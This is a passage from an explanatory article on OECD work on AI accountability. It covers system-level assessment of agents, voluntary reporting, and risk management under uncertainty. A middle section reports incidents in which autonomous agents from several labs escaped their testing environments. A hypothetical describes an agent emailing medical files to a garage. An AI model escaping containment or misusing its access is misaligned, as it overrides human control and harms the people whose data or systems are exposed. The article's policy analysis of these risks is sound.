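The last row matters most for Perset's reading of accountability. Assessing the whole system means looking at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. In the insurance example, a test of the model alone might show that it writes polite and accurate letters, but not that the agent could open medical files and email them to a garage. Small companies can do this kind of check too. One micro-enterprise said it examines each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

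These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The organisations volunteered, and a company with no plan for its agents has little reason to say so in public. The answers also describe practices without showing that they work. But some of the 18 organisations that didn't describe a system-level assessment may carry one out anyway.

Businesses have reason to like the scheme because a multinational would prefer one report to a dozen. Paula Goldman of Salesforce wrote on the OECD's blog in July about how it could reduce fragmentation in AI governance. Perset has argued for this interoperability since 2022. It makes companies easier to compare, but the framework does not penalize a company that stops reporting.

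The OECD also published *Agentic AI in organisations* in September 2026, based on interviews with practitioners in several regions and sectors. The difficulties it covers include human oversight and interactions between agents. The OECD is its only listed author, so it isn't a statement by Perset either.

### Agents that left their test environments

The OECD post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026) opens with recent incidents in which autonomous agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Perset did not write the post, which is by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

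They argued that ordinary risk assessment requires estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and that for many emerging AI risks nobody can estimate either with confidence. There is little history to learn from, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what they do after release. This is a problem for the risk cycle Perset presented in Lisbon, because it is hard for governments to treat a risk in proportion to its size if they can't assess it.

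A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If an agent could cause $1 billion of damage in a year, and experts put the chance between one in a thousand and one in ten, the expected loss would be between $1 million and $100 million. A safeguard that prevented the damage and cost $20 million a year would be worth buying at the high estimate but not at the low one.

Régis and her co-authors drew on a guide developed with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading, and keeping the ability to change course. For example, a bank that can disconnect any agent from its payment system within a minute will lose less if one fails, however likely failure is. They also warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late. Businesses are adopting AI without waiting for that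 evidence. The share of firms using AI across the OECD rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

A government investing in resilience still needs estimates, because it has a limited budget and must choose which vulnerabilities to fix first. Under Perset's version of accountability, the companies that build and deploy an agent are responsible for what it does. The cost of resilience falls mostly on everyone else, including the bank in this example, which may have had no part in building the agent that attacked it. Governments will need both accountability and resilience, since an agent could cause far more damage than the company responsible could ever repay.

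The escapes have also added to calls for slower AI development. Perset doesn't take a position on those calls in her comments to TIME or her post on sandboxes.
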